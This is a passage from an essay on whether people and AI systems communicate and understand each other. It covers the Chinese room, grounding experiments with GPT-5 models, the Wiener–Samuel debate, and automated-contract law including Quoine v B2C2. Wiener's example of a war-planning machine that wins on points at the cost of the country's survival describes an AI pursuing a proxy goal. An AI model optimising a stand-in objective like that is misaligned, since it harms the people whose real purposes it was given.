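Fenoglio holds that exchanges between machines may have effects but have no communicative standing unless a person takes them up. This condition has an odd consequence for agents. Suppose the booking agent buys the ticket from the railway's software in the morning, and no person looks at the exchange until the evening. Until then, the exchange has no communicative standing, even though the railway has had the money for hours and has refused the seat to someone else.

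Fenoglio also claims that greater capability changes none of this. A more powerful model is more persuasive, which makes the three conditions easier to forget, but they still hold. Full participation means being in a position where other people can challenge and penalise you, and he says no behaviour could prove that a machine is in such a position. This is close to the earlier point that training alone cannot give an agent standing. His claim is true almost by definition, and he leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

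The problem is his move from a machine's standing to its internal workings. He writes that a model that has learned from people's ratings has not absorbed the reasons behind them, because there is "nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". We cannot infer this from the model's lack of standing, just as we cannot infer from a bright ten-year-old's lack of standing that she does not understand a promise.

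### The Chinese room

Esposito also assumes that algorithms understand nothing, partly because the designers of translation programs gave up on teaching them grammar, and neither the programs nor the programmers know Chinese. But Claude 3.5 Haiku learned a method of addition in training that nobody taught it, so a program may have learned something even if its engineers left it out.

The best-known argument for her premise does not depend on how engineers build a program. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing, and he looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back the symbols it prescribes. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are corresponding with a native speaker. They might send in a story about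 a man who storms out of a restaurant when his hamburger arrives burnt, and ask whether he ate it. Searle would pass back the Chinese for "no" without knowing that the story mentioned a hamburger.

The man in Searle's room is like the clerk who writes down 18 without knowing what it is. Searle argued that a computer running the same program also has only symbols and rules for handling them by their shape. If using these does not make the man understand Chinese, it cannot make the computer understand it.

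According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and the slips, and the whole system understands Chinese. He need not understand it himself, just as nobody expects a single neuron to understand English. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. His critics don't think this settles the question. If someone asked him in Chinese what the customer was angry about, he would give a sensible answer, but if they asked him in English, he would have no idea. They conclude that his head might now contain two systems that understand different things, and that his English-speaking self cannot report on what the other understands.

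The robot reply would add cameras and mechanical arms to Searle's Chinese room, so that the symbol for a hamburger is connected to actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera signals would reach him as more symbols. Cappelen and Dever set this debate aside in their book, but their approach weakens his answer. The symbol may be about hamburgers even if Searle cannot tell that from inside the room, just as "Feynman" refers to a particular person even though nobody can tell whom from the speaker's brain. Whether anything in the room understands the symbol is a separate question.

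Other critics suggested a program that imitates every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replied that a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet. That is true, but a phone that simulates a pocket calculator still produces real sums. Much of the dispute is about whether simulating understanding would produce real understanding in the same way.

The story also relies on the picture of a man leafing through a book. Paul and Patricia Churchland pointed out in 1990 that someone who waves a magnet about in a dark room produces no visible light, although light consists of electromagnetic waves, because the waving is far too slow. The clerk would also be far too slow if she worked out a model's reply by hand, and her impression that nothing in the paperwork understands anything may be as unreliable as concluding from the dark room that light is not electromagnetic.

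### Do language models understand after all?

Searle's argument, like Fenoglio's, does not depend on how good the answers are. So better answers could not refute it, but it also cannot explain why a current model responds so much better than DOCTOR to someone who is swallowing poison. People need a word for what has changed, and "understanding" is the obvious candidate.

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever argue that systems like ChatGPT literally understand, know, believe, want and intend things. They start from observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and then link one mental capacity to another. For example, answering a question requires knowledge, and knowledge requires belief. To the objection that such a system only predicts the next word, they reply that a low-level description of what something does cannot show that it does nothing else.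 When critics point out that ChatGPT makes mistakes and invents things, Cappelen and Dever reply that people do too. They leave consciousness out of their argument.

Cappelen and Dever's argument is weakest at its start. People also say that a blood test "found" something without thinking that the test knows what it found. Stone and Stojnić discuss the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 for a holiday camp for his children and got almost a dozen suggestions, all real. They take this to show that the output referred to camps and contained true statements about them, and that this requires no mind behind the output. If they are right, Cappelen and Dever need "answering" to mean more than producing a true and relevant sentence, and their opponents deny that it does.

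Guinzburg's conversation can support either side. ChatGPT's replies fitted her questions so well that she took a while to become suspicious. It may have understood the questions and bluffed about the essays, like a student who had not done the reading. Or it may have understood neither, and its replies fitted because flattery suits almost any question about one's own writing.

A better test is to ask the agent "what if" questions, like those that show how well a person understands an algorithm. If the traveller's first train is twenty minutes late, which of the three changes will she miss? What if she leaves an hour earlier, or has to be back by Saturday night? An agent that answers many such questions correctly has a fairly accurate and connected grasp of the journey, which is roughly how Zhu and colleagues define understanding, so it would be misleading to say that it understands nothing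 about the trip.

Searle would say that the questions are irrelevant. His story is persuasive partly because the man in the room has no experience of understanding Chinese, and answers about trains cannot show whether software has experiences. Cappelen and Dever exclude consciousness, so the two sides may partly be arguing about different things. Esposito does not need to take a side, because her theory requires only that people can communicate without sharing thoughts. That would still be true if the machine had thoughts.

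### Would random answers count too?

A theory that requires so little of the machine may count too much as communication. Suppose the booking company secretly replaces its agent with a program that picks replies at random from old conversations. The traveller asks whether the direct train is worth another forty euros. The program replies, "Yes, I think so," and she takes this as advice and buys the ticket. This looks like a completed communication. The case is plausible, since the sociologist Harold Garfinkel found in the 1960s that students readily made sense of random answers from a supposed counsellor.

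Esposito can reply that the algorithm must react to the user's request by criteria that are "not random". The random program does not react to anything, so the traveller is only meeting her own ideas, like a child with a doll. But Esposito adds that the user does not know the criteria and does not need to. The traveller therefore cannot see the difference between the agent and the random program, because it lies inside the machine. The theory depends on the machine more than it first seemed to, since her understanding alone does not decide whether she is communicating with a partner.

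Luhmann's followers could also accept the result, as they accept the wave at the fly. But Esposito notes that such one-sided cases must remain exceptions, because people soon find them hard to coordinate. For example, the traveller will notice something odd when she asks which platform the train leaves from and the answer is "Yes, I think so."

Cappelen and Dever can rule out random answers more directly. If a random number generator gave Lucie 550, there would be no training to connect the number to creditworthiness. She would learn nothing about her finances from it, even if SmartCredit would have given her the same score.

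Fenoglio would leave it to people to reject the random answers. That works only if they notice them, and they may never suspect a lucky guess. People usually judge an answer partly by where it comes from. Passengers rely on a station clock because it keeps good time. If it had stopped, they would not be entitled to rely on it, even at the two moments a day when it is right. People set the standard for a reliable clock, but whether a particular clock meets it depends on how that clock works.

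The traveller cannot distinguish the agent from the random program by a single reply. She could ask each one why it recommends the direct train, then tell it that the meeting has moved to Monday and ask again. Both programs may well give a different answer the second time, but only the agent's will take the new day into account.

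## What happens when people and machines try to agree on what they mean?

The traveller could expose the random program by asking a second question, but she would have to suspect something first. Long before chatbots, researchers watched people happily keep interacting with a partner that contributed almost nothing.

### The random counsellor and ELIZA

Ten of Harold Garfinkel's students discussed their personal problems over an intercom with someone they thought was a counsellor, according to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*. This person could answer only yes or no, and the students did not know that the answers were random. One student asked whether he should come to school every night after supper to study, and the answer was no. He then reported that the counsellor had told him not to come to school and study, though everything in this advice except the "no"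 came from his own question.

Contradictions in the counsellor's answers did not discourage the students. Some decided that he had learned more between answers and changed his mind, or that he had a deeper purpose. Others reinterpreted an earlier answer. The students generally found the advice helpful.

These exchanges were communication by Luhmann's definition, but they are poor evidence that two parties can agree on what they mean. Nobody meant anything by the "no", so nothing in the experiment could have shown that a student had misunderstood it.

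DOCTOR, the imitation therapist of the 1960s, was a set of rules for Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA. Unlike the counsellor's answers, its replies depended on what people typed. If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about their family. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

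He thought the people supplied most of the meaning in these conversations, and he had picked a role that made this easy for them. If a therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient does not conclude that the therapist has never heard of boats, whereas a customer would soon give up on a booking clerk who said the same thing.

### A photocopier that gave instructions

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, studied a task that people could get wrong. While working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, she filmed newcomers using a large photocopier with a computerised help system. The system guided them like this:

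1. It asked about the originals and the copies the user wanted.
2. It used the answers to select a ready-made plan for the job.
3. It displayed an instruction and waited for a sign that the user had carried it out.
4. It matched that sign to a place in the plan and displayed the next instruction.

The signs were choices on the screen and a few physical events, such as someone putting paper in a tray or closing a cover. The system treated anyone who produced the right sign as following the plan. But the users had never seen the plan, and had to work out from each instruction what they were meant to do.

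Suppose two newcomers want to copy three pages of a bound journal. They lay the first page on the glass, close the cover and press start, and a copy comes out. The display then shows the instruction to place the original on the glass again, because the machine's plan repeats this step for every page. One of them asks the other whether they did something wrong. They lift the cover, straighten the journal and copy the first page again. The machine registers a cover opening, a cover closing and a start, just as it would have if they had turned the page. It moves on to page three, and they now have two copies of page one.

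Anyone standing next to them would have heard the question, but the machine had no microphone and could not tell whether they had paused because they were puzzled or because they were finding the next page.

Suchman reproduces a career interview in which two people solved a similar problem in seconds. The counsellor was reading out a student's courses from the previous term, and the student was answering with his grades. The counsellor moved on to the current term and said "English 101?" in the same way. The student's expression changed, but he said nothing, since he had no grade to report. "That's what you've got now," the counsellor added, and the student nodded. A moment later the student corrected him about a biology course.

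Suchman concluded that people understand each other largely because they can notice and repair misunderstandings, so they don't need to recognise one another's intentions reliably the first time. A current model with a camera and a microphone could detect much of what the photocopier in her study missed, but it might not use this information to repair a misunderstanding.

### Common ground

In 1991, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described grounding, which is what people do to check and confirm that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. Grounding adds to their common ground. A fact becomes part of it only when each person knows the fact and knows that the other does too. If two colleagues have separately heard that the 9:14 is not running, neither can say "the later one, then" until each realises that the other has heard too.

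Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, explain how grounding works. One person presents something, such as "put the red piece at the top". The other accepts it, perhaps just by doing it, or asks which red piece. If asked, the first person repairs the description by saying "the one with three stripes". They move on once they understand each other well enough for now, which Clark and Brennan called the grounding criterion. This criterion is stricter for an air traffic controller, who needs to be certain which runway a pilot means, than for two people chatting in a checkout queue, who can leave a lot unclarified.

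Clark and Brennan also held that people try to keep their combined effort low. Giving a rough description and letting the listener ask questions is usually quicker than composing one that nobody could misunderstand.

Psychologists have long studied this process with reference games. A "director" describes an object that has no obvious name, and a "matcher" has to find it among similar ones. As the two return to the same objects, their descriptions get shorter. "The one that looks like an amber-orange coloured dinosaur" becomes "the dinosaur". Brennan and Clark called this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two people to see a thing in a certain way. Unlike Garfinkel, the experimenter knows the right answer and can tell when a pair only seems to understand each other, because the matcher picks the wrong object.

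### Twelve baskets

Brennan recently worked on a study that had a machine play this game. In that study, *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 89 pairs matched pictures of baskets by typing messages to each other. The director saw 12 baskets in a certain order and described them one at a time. The matcher saw the same 12 plus a few extras, and tried to put the 12 in the director's order. Each pair played four rounds, with the same baskets in a new order each time. The AI partner was GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. The researchers turned off its reasoning so that it would reply quickly.

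The 32 human pairs placed about 80 per cent of the baskets correctly in the first round and over 90 per cent in the fourth, an average gain of 4.0 percentage points per round. They also used fewer and fewer words. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket, and a director in another pair referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which would be useless to anyone else.

When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85 per cent and fell by an average of 15.3 points per round, or about 46 points from the first round to the last. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it kept adding new details to its descriptions. Some matchers asked questions at first and then seemed to give up.

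Pairs in which a person directed GPT-5.2 had the lowest accuracy in the first round and did not improve, although they typed far more than the human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5.2 started at 92 per cent accuracy and fell to 77. They confirmed almost everything at length, where a human matcher would type "got it".

Turning the model's reasoning off may have made these results worse. In a follow-up with reasoning on, two copies of GPT-5.2 placed between 92 and 100 per cent of the baskets correctly in the fourth round. Zeng and colleagues point out that accuracy did not rise steadily from round to round, but it started at 92 per cent or higher, which left little room to improve. They ran each setting only once or twice, too few times to be sure.

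### Fifty rounds of tangrams

A month later, *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar experiment with a very different result for AI pairs. The experiment used tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes that look vaguely like people. Each pair played 50 rounds with the same ten figures. After each round, both partners saw which figure the director had meant and which one the matcher had chosen, and they swapped roles. The AI was GPT-5 with its reasoning set to low. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

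Human pairs improved from 81 to 93 per cent, and their average description shrank from 20 words to 6. Pairs of a person and GPT-5 rose from 54 to only about 70 per cent. Two copies of GPT-5 started at 56 per cent and reached 99 per cent by the fourth time through the figures, but their messages stayed at nearly 60 words.

| Pair | Baskets: change in accuracy per round | Tangrams: accuracy at first | Tangrams: accuracy at the end |
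|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | +4.0 points | 81% | 93% |
| A person and an AI | −1.1 points (person directing), −15.3 points (AI directing) | 54% | about 70% |
| Two copies of an AI | −5.3 points | 56% | 99% |

People mostly described the figures with comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 mostly listed shapes and angles, at least when it was talking to another copy of itself. In games between people, 68 per cent of the descriptions were purely comparisons, against 5 per cent in games between two copies of GPT-5.

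Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the mixed pairs failed only because GPT-5 wrote in an unhelpful style. A new prompt told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Messages in the mixed pairs became as short as those between people, and accuracy rose a little, but human pairs were still clearly more accurate. With the same prompt, two copies of GPT-5 playing together were brief and highly accurate. GPT-5 could therefore play the game in a humanlike style, but this did not make it a good partner for a human.

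Participants did not always notice what was wrong. With the new prompt, 59 per cent thought GPT-5 was a person, compared with 12 per cent with the original.

### Why did the AI pairs differ?

Members of both teams then worked together to find out why AI pairs had improved in one study and got worse in the other. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) used the baskets again and ran 40 games between copies of GPT-5.2 or of the newer GPT-5.5. In half of the games, they told the models to be "concise but informative". In the other half, they explicitly demanded brevity, with instructions such as "SERIOUSLY—in later rounds just 1-2 words".

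The polite request had little effect. GPT-5.2 averaged about 1,250 words per round and GPT-5.5 about 710. The blunt order cut these figures by 63 and 76 per cent respectively. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 was using fewer than three words per basket, with labels like "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and still placed 97.5 per cent of them correctly.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the prompt explains why the earlier studies disagreed. It does explain the difference in length, but it explains the difference in accuracy less convincingly, because accuracy in the new games was high with both prompts.

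Access to earlier pictures may matter more. In the first basket study, GPT-5.2 received the text of the earlier rounds but not the pictures, whereas a person who has just matched twelve baskets remembers roughly what they looked like. The new study gave the models every earlier picture, marked to show which placements had been right, and the steep decline disappeared. The researchers didn't test this change separately, and no people took part, so it is unclear how much of the 15.3-point loss per round would remain if GPT-5.2 directed people under the new conditions. Some disadvantage would probably remain, because GPT-5 had access to earlier rounds in the tangram games and still did badly with human partners.

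Older models may have had more basic problems. *TRACE* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell in which human pairs improved from 78 to 96 per cent over six rounds of tangrams. Pairs of AI agents, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, did not form comparable conventions.

Short labels don't prove that two models have reached an agreement. When a person shortens a description to "the dinosaur", this is evidence that she expects her partner to know which figure she means, since otherwise she would be wasting their time. A model instructed to use two words will do so whether or not it has grounds to expect its partner to understand. Long descriptions don't prove that agreement is missing, either. A person saves effort by typing less, but GPT-5 has no such reason to shorten a 60-word description.

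### Agreeing with a partner or with everyone

A better test is whether two partners' wording depends on their having talked to each other. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, compared 42 human pairs with 45 pairs of GPT-5, this time with reasoning set to high. They also created artificial pairs by combining one speaker's part of a round with another speaker's part from a different game. Both speakers had described the same figure at about the same stage of their games, but they had never talked to each other.

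If partners develop their own terms, real pairs should share more wording than artificial pairs, whose members were never partners. Among humans, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. Copies of GPT-5 described the figures alike whether or not they had been partners. About 98 per cent of their turns contained shared wording in both kinds of pair, with no clear difference between the two.

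This is fairly good evidence that GPT-5 did not need a shared history to arrive at the same words, but weaker evidence that the history made no difference. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, and almost any two descriptions of that length will have something in common, so the measure could hardly have shown an effect. The AI games were also shorter, because the researchers stopped a game as soon as the model gave away the label of the target figure. A typical AI pair returned to the same figure less than twice, compared with about four times for human pairs.

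The tangram games of Jones and colleagues suggest that history matters in some way. If one copy's descriptions had been obvious to another from the beginning, the AI pairs would have started above 56 per cent. Something in the first ten rounds helped them. They may have agreed on terms, or the feedback may have taught each copy which figure a certain kind of description fits. What it learned that way would be just as useful with any other copy.

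Swapping partners halfway through would help distinguish these explanations. A person who joins a game late doesn't know which figure the players call "the dinosaur". If GPT-5 could take over from another copy without losing accuracy, its conventions would be more like a dialect the copies already share than an agreement made during the game.

### Asking, correcting and admitting doubt

Partners who see things differently can still succeed if they notice misunderstandings and fix them. Poelitz and colleagues studied this in puzzle games that 40 people played with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model older than GPT-5. A helper saw a pattern of four pieces and told a worker, who had 24 pieces to choose from, how to build it. The person was the helper in some games and the worker in others. In half of the games, the helper could also see the worker's board.

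Human-AI pairs got more puzzles right when the helper could see the board, as human pairs had in earlier research. People working together normally ask and check more to make up for a hidden board, but the human-AI pairs did this less. The conversations suggest a reason. When one person asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 said it could not see the board and moved straight on to the next piece. Another person told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle.

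People adapted to GPT-4.1 more than it adapted to them. Its messages referred to the pieces by the ID numbers its software used, and some people began to do the same, writing things like "put ID0 on 0,0". This is a kind of convention, and a very reliable one for a computer, but the people had to remember or look up the numbers.

A model may also acknowledge a correction and then fail to act on it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) examined this in Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The gap between acknowledging and acting was small overall, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its behaviour slightly more often than it acknowledged a correction. The problem was most visible in programming tasks, where other code may already depend on an early assumption by the time the user corrects it.

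In September 2026 the puzzle team tested whether newer models ask more questions. They replayed instructions from the recorded games to three models (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*). GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5 per cent of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7 per cent and GPT-5.5, the newest, on 6.2 per cent.

The models did not always show doubt when they should have. The researchers asked them to spread their confidence over the available pieces. Vaguer instructions led the models to spread it more widely, as one would hope. But adding several similar-looking pieces to the board raised the error rate from 19 to 50 per cent and hardly changed the spread. The models tended to settle on one of the lookalikes with nearly as much confidence as they would have had in the right piece.

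The people in these games could not easily catch such errors. Another 210 people read parts of the recorded conversations and judged GPT-4.1's moves from the helper's position, without being able to intervene. GPT-4.1 often only repeated the instruction, so a helper who had asked for the pink piece would read that the pink piece was now in place. When participants saw its original messages, they accepted 79 per cent of the correct moves and 78 per cent of the wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece GPT-4.1 had actually placed, participants accepted only 57 per cent of the wrong moves.

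Expressions of doubt helped further, but only when they were attached to the wrong moves. In one version the researchers, who knew the answers, added doubt to about half of the wrong moves. Participants then accepted 36 per cent of the wrong moves, not much more than the 30 per cent accepted by people who could see the board. In another version the researchers added doubt wherever GPT-4.1's confidence was low. Participants accepted 50 per cent of the wrong moves and also became more suspicious of the correct ones. Misplaced doubt can leave people worse off than a plain description of what the machine has done.

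A model's clarifying questions can also mislead people. *Is That Clear?* (2026) points out that people who answer them may feel understood and check the model's next answer less carefully. Garfinkel's students also felt understood, although their counsellor had not listened to them.

### What did the successful pairs share?

Human pairs and pairs of GPT-5 copies both did better than mixed pairs, but knowledge of each other's inner workings cannot explain why. The people knew nothing about their partners' neurons, and GPT-5's prompt contained only the rules of the game, with no information about the parameters of the copy it was playing with.

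Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need a shared "interpretative stance", meaning compatible ways of perceiving and sorting things. Two people looking at a tangram are both likely to notice the ice skater, while two copies of GPT-5 are likely to notice the same angles because they have the same training. This would also explain why the humanlike prompt did not close the gap in accuracy, since it changed how GPT-5 wrote but probably not how it processed the pictures. Davidson's account of meaning suggests something similar, because his triangle works only if both parties find the same things similar.

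If this explanation is right, two different AI models should also have trouble with each other. Zeng and colleagues tested this in the first basket study. By the fourth round, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were placing only half of the baskets correctly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 placed 8 per cent correctly when GPT-5.2 directed and 63 per cent when Claude did. Each figure again comes from only one or two games, and the models did not have the earlier pictures, but the results suggest that being a machine is not enough to make a model a good partner for another.

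The attitudes of the human players were probably also part of the problem. People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, and someone who thinks she is talking to a machine may not try as hard to resolve a misunderstanding. But the mixed pairs still lagged behind in the second tangram experiment, where most people took GPT-5 for a person.

A failure to learn from feedback may also have contributed. People tended to reuse a description more closely if it had worked the last time. GPT-5 did the same when it played with a copy of itself, but not when it directed a person. With the humanlike prompt, it did begin to repeat what had worked, but its pairs still fell short of the human level.

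None of these experiments varied how much people knew about the machine. A player who had learned that GPT-5 responds better to "large triangle pointing left" than to "ice skater" might have done much better, even without knowing why. This would be predictive understanding, like that of people who can tell how a feed will rank two posts. The results suggest that partners who see things in similar ways can do without knowledge of each other's mechanisms, but such knowledge might still help partners who see things differently.

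### What the games leave out

In all of these games, the experimenter gives the partners a shared goal. Neither partner has a reason to bluff or needs to promise anything. People who played with an AI partner typed in English, for about an hour in the basket study. They could not point, and neither partner could follow the other's gaze. No person played live with GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these experiments.

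Outside the laboratory, people have ways to avoid having to agree on what to call things. Railways number their trains so that passengers don't have to describe them. A traveller who types "the 9:14 on Friday" can be fairly sure that a booking agent will find the right train, even if the two would never agree on a name for an unfamiliar shape such as a tangram.

"As cheaply as possible" is harder to agree on because it doesn't refer to anything the traveller and the agent can both look at. If a pair disagree about which basket is "the scary rodent", the experimenter can show them the picture. The traveller and the agent have nothing similar to check when they need to decide how much inconvenience a saving of forty euros is worth, and the traveller may not know herself until somebody asks her.

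## Does starting a machine count as understanding what it will do?

The partners in the matching games could ask questions and try again in the next round, but someone who starts a machine often gets only one attempt, and the machine may finish before they can react. Philosophers worried about this long before software could spend money, and courts have since had to decide what a person agrees to by starting a machine.

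### Pulling a bell and pressing a button

In *The Crisis of European Sciences* (1936), Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of how things appear in experience), complained that mathematics had become a mere technique. Geometry began with people who measured fields and knew what they were measuring. Their successors could get results by moving letters around according to rules, as in cards or chess, without the insight that had given the rules their meaning. Husserl thought such techniques were necessary, but he wanted the people who used them to be able to recover the original insight.

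A tiler who presses "equals" on a phone could come to understand why the calculation works by learning Euclid's proof. The traveller who presses "go" on the booking agent can't do the same, and neither can its engineers, because the trained model's parameters don't apply an insight that someone once had. If people find out why the model works, they will be discovering it for the first time.

The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg answered Husserl in a 1963 essay on technology and the "life-world", the familiar world that people take for granted. In one of his examples, a visitor rings an old mechanical doorbell with their own arm, but rings an electric one with a small finger movement that could just as well switch on a light. Blumenberg wrote that people no longer produce such an effect but only trigger it, and that the button hides everything that happens between the press and the ring.

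Blumenberg was calmer about this than Husserl. Science is an endless task that each generation hands on to the next, and nobody would make much progress if they had to think through every earlier insight again. Blumenberg saw what Husserl regarded as a loss as something people had given up in order to make progress. *Hans Blumenberg’s Anthropology of Instrumental Reason* (Plagne, 2017) connects Blumenberg's defence of modern technology with his view of humans as poorly adapted animals who survive by keeping nature at a distance. Technology also saves time, though people tend to fill that time with more tasks. The editorial in *Konfigurationen der Zeitlichkeit* (Friedrich, Gehring and colleagues, 2021) mentions the danger that this will overburden them, in its summary of an essay on Blumenberg by Sebastian Lederle.

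A visitor who doesn't know how an electric bell works still understands what it will do. The "go" button therefore can't be troubling just because pressing it is so unlike buying a ticket. A more important difference is that the bell's button triggers a sound that is already set, while no particular purchase has been set when the traveller presses "go".

The Austrian philosopher Günther Anders had a different worry about buttons. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* (Fuchs, 2017) describes his idea of a "Promethean gap" between what people can produce and what they can imagine. One of his main examples was the atom bomb. A bomber crew might correctly predict the number of deaths, but nobody can picture or mourn that many people. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* applies the idea to any damage that people do by pressing a button or prompting an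 AI system. If Anders was right, even an accurate prediction can fall short of understanding. The traveller had the opposite problem, because she could easily have imagined three changes of train but had not thought of them.

### Can anything come out that nobody put in?

In May 1960, *Science* published Norbert Wiener's article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", which argued against the comforting idea that machines cannot go beyond their makers. As evidence, Wiener used a program that learned to play draughts and, after some hours of training, could beat the man who had written it, an IBM engineer named Arthur Samuel. *Science* published Samuel's refutation in September.

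Wiener feared that people would understand such machines too late to correct them. So he concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want, and not a "colorful imitation" of it. He imagined a machine that learns to plan wars by playing war games. If the games award victory on points, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

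Anders told a similar story about General Douglas MacArthur and a computer in the Korean War. The computer accepted only numbers, so lost lives and ruined countries had to be entered as profit or loss. Fuchs writes that MacArthur consulted the computer, while Political Theology says it took over his decisions. Because these accounts differ, it is safer to treat the story as a parable than as history.

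Samuel replied that a machine is not a genie, and that unless it malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. For example, he gave his own program a list of features of a position to consider and a rule for adjusting the importance of each one from experience. The program worked out the numbers itself, but it used his rule to do so.

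"Put in" can mean that a result follows from what someone supplied, or that the person had the result in mind. The answer 18 is in a sense already contained in 252, 198 and Euclid's rule, but someone who types in the two numbers need not have thought of it. Likewise, everything Samuel's program did followed from what he had put in, but he could not have predicted its moves. If he could have, he would have played as well as it did. Samuel was right about where the moves came from, but Wiener was right that knowing this may not help the person who presses the button.

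Samuel also wrote as if each machine had one programmer. *Making Mistakes with Machines* (Dhanoa, 2021) describes the "flash crash" of 2010, when a major index of American share prices fell by nine per cent, much of it within minutes. A fund's program sold an unusually large position. High-frequency trading programs at first bought some of what it sold, then sold aggressively themselves. The programs followed their code, but the crash came from how they reacted to one another, which no single programmer had designed.

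### What did the traveller intend?

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in *Intention* (1957) that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank belongs to Smith. If someone asks why he is sawing Smith's plank, he can truthfully reply that he didn't know he was. His single act is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank".

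When the traveller pressed "go", she was starting the agent, buying a ticket to Lyon and buying the cheapest one available. She was also buying a non-refundable ticket with three changes. She could explain why she was doing any of the first three things, but if asked why she was buying a ticket with three changes, she would say she didn't know she was.

The agent still bought what the traveller asked for, which was whichever ticket was cheapest. Similarly, a diner who orders the soup of the day intends to order whatever soup the kitchen has made. If it turns out to be leek, she did not intend to order leek soup, but she can't reasonably send it back on the grounds that she never asked for leek.

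Another of Anscombe's examples is a man who goes shopping with a list, followed by a detective who writes down everything he buys. If the man's list includes butter and he comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, which he can't correct by changing the list. If the detective's record doesn't match what the man bought, the record is wrong. The traveller's instruction is like the shopping list, because it sets out what the agent is to do and doesn't forecast what the agent will do. She can therefore understand her own instruction completely and still be unable to predict the result.

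The Lyon ticket matched the list, but the list left out things she cared about. This problem is close to Wiener's worry about purposes.

### Contracts that nobody read

If buyers could escape any contract whose details they had not thought about, nobody could rely on an automated sale. Courts had to deal with this problem before computers were common.

In the English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Francis Thornton drove up to a London car park and a machine gave him a ticket. The ticket referred to conditions displayed inside, one of which excluded the company's liability for injuries to customers. Thornton had an accident there and sued. Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of an automatic machine makes an offer by holding it ready for customers, who accept by putting in their money or, in this case, by driving up to the entrance. A customer who then changes his mind can "protest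 to the machine, even swear at it", but he has already made a contract. The conditions also came after the contract was made, so they did not protect the company.

Nobody at the company needed to know that Thornton had arrived. The company had agreed in advance, by setting up the machine, to deal with whoever came. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) discusses an English case from 2007 that extended this reasoning to software. Insurers had let a program issue policies using criteria they had approved, and each policy bound the insurer even while nobody at the insurer knew it existed.

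In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted a more general version of the principle in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can use as a template for their own laws. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they haven't, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out. An unexpected outcome is not enough to prevent attribution.

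The official guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law explains that the user need not be aware of the system's individual operations, and that nobody has to establish what the user had in mind. To identify the user, a court might ask who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The drafters considered adding a rule about states of mind. One suggestion was to infer a person's intent from the system's design and the circumstances in which they started it, but the drafters left this to judges. Article 7 also does not address who must pay for a loss or who deserves moral blame.

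### 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin

Judges in Singapore had already had to decide what a trader knew about a bargain that his software made while he was asleep. Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies. B2C2, an English company, traded there using software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost entirely himself. On 19 April 2017 the software sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate of around 0.04 bitcoin for one ether, they were worth about 12 bitcoin. The price was 250 times too high, for the following reasons:

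1. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program. This program did about 98 per cent of the exchange's market-making, which means placing offers to buy and sell so that other traders can always find a partner. It lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
2. Over the next six days, trades used up most of the orders that were left.
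3. The exchange's software judged from the few remaining orders that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price.
4. B2C2's software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, so that the software would keep running if it found too few. It now offered ether at about that price, and the exchange matched the orders in 13 trades.

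Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. Filled orders were irreversible under its terms, so B2C2 sued for breach of contract. B2C2 won at trial and again on appeal, by four judges to one.

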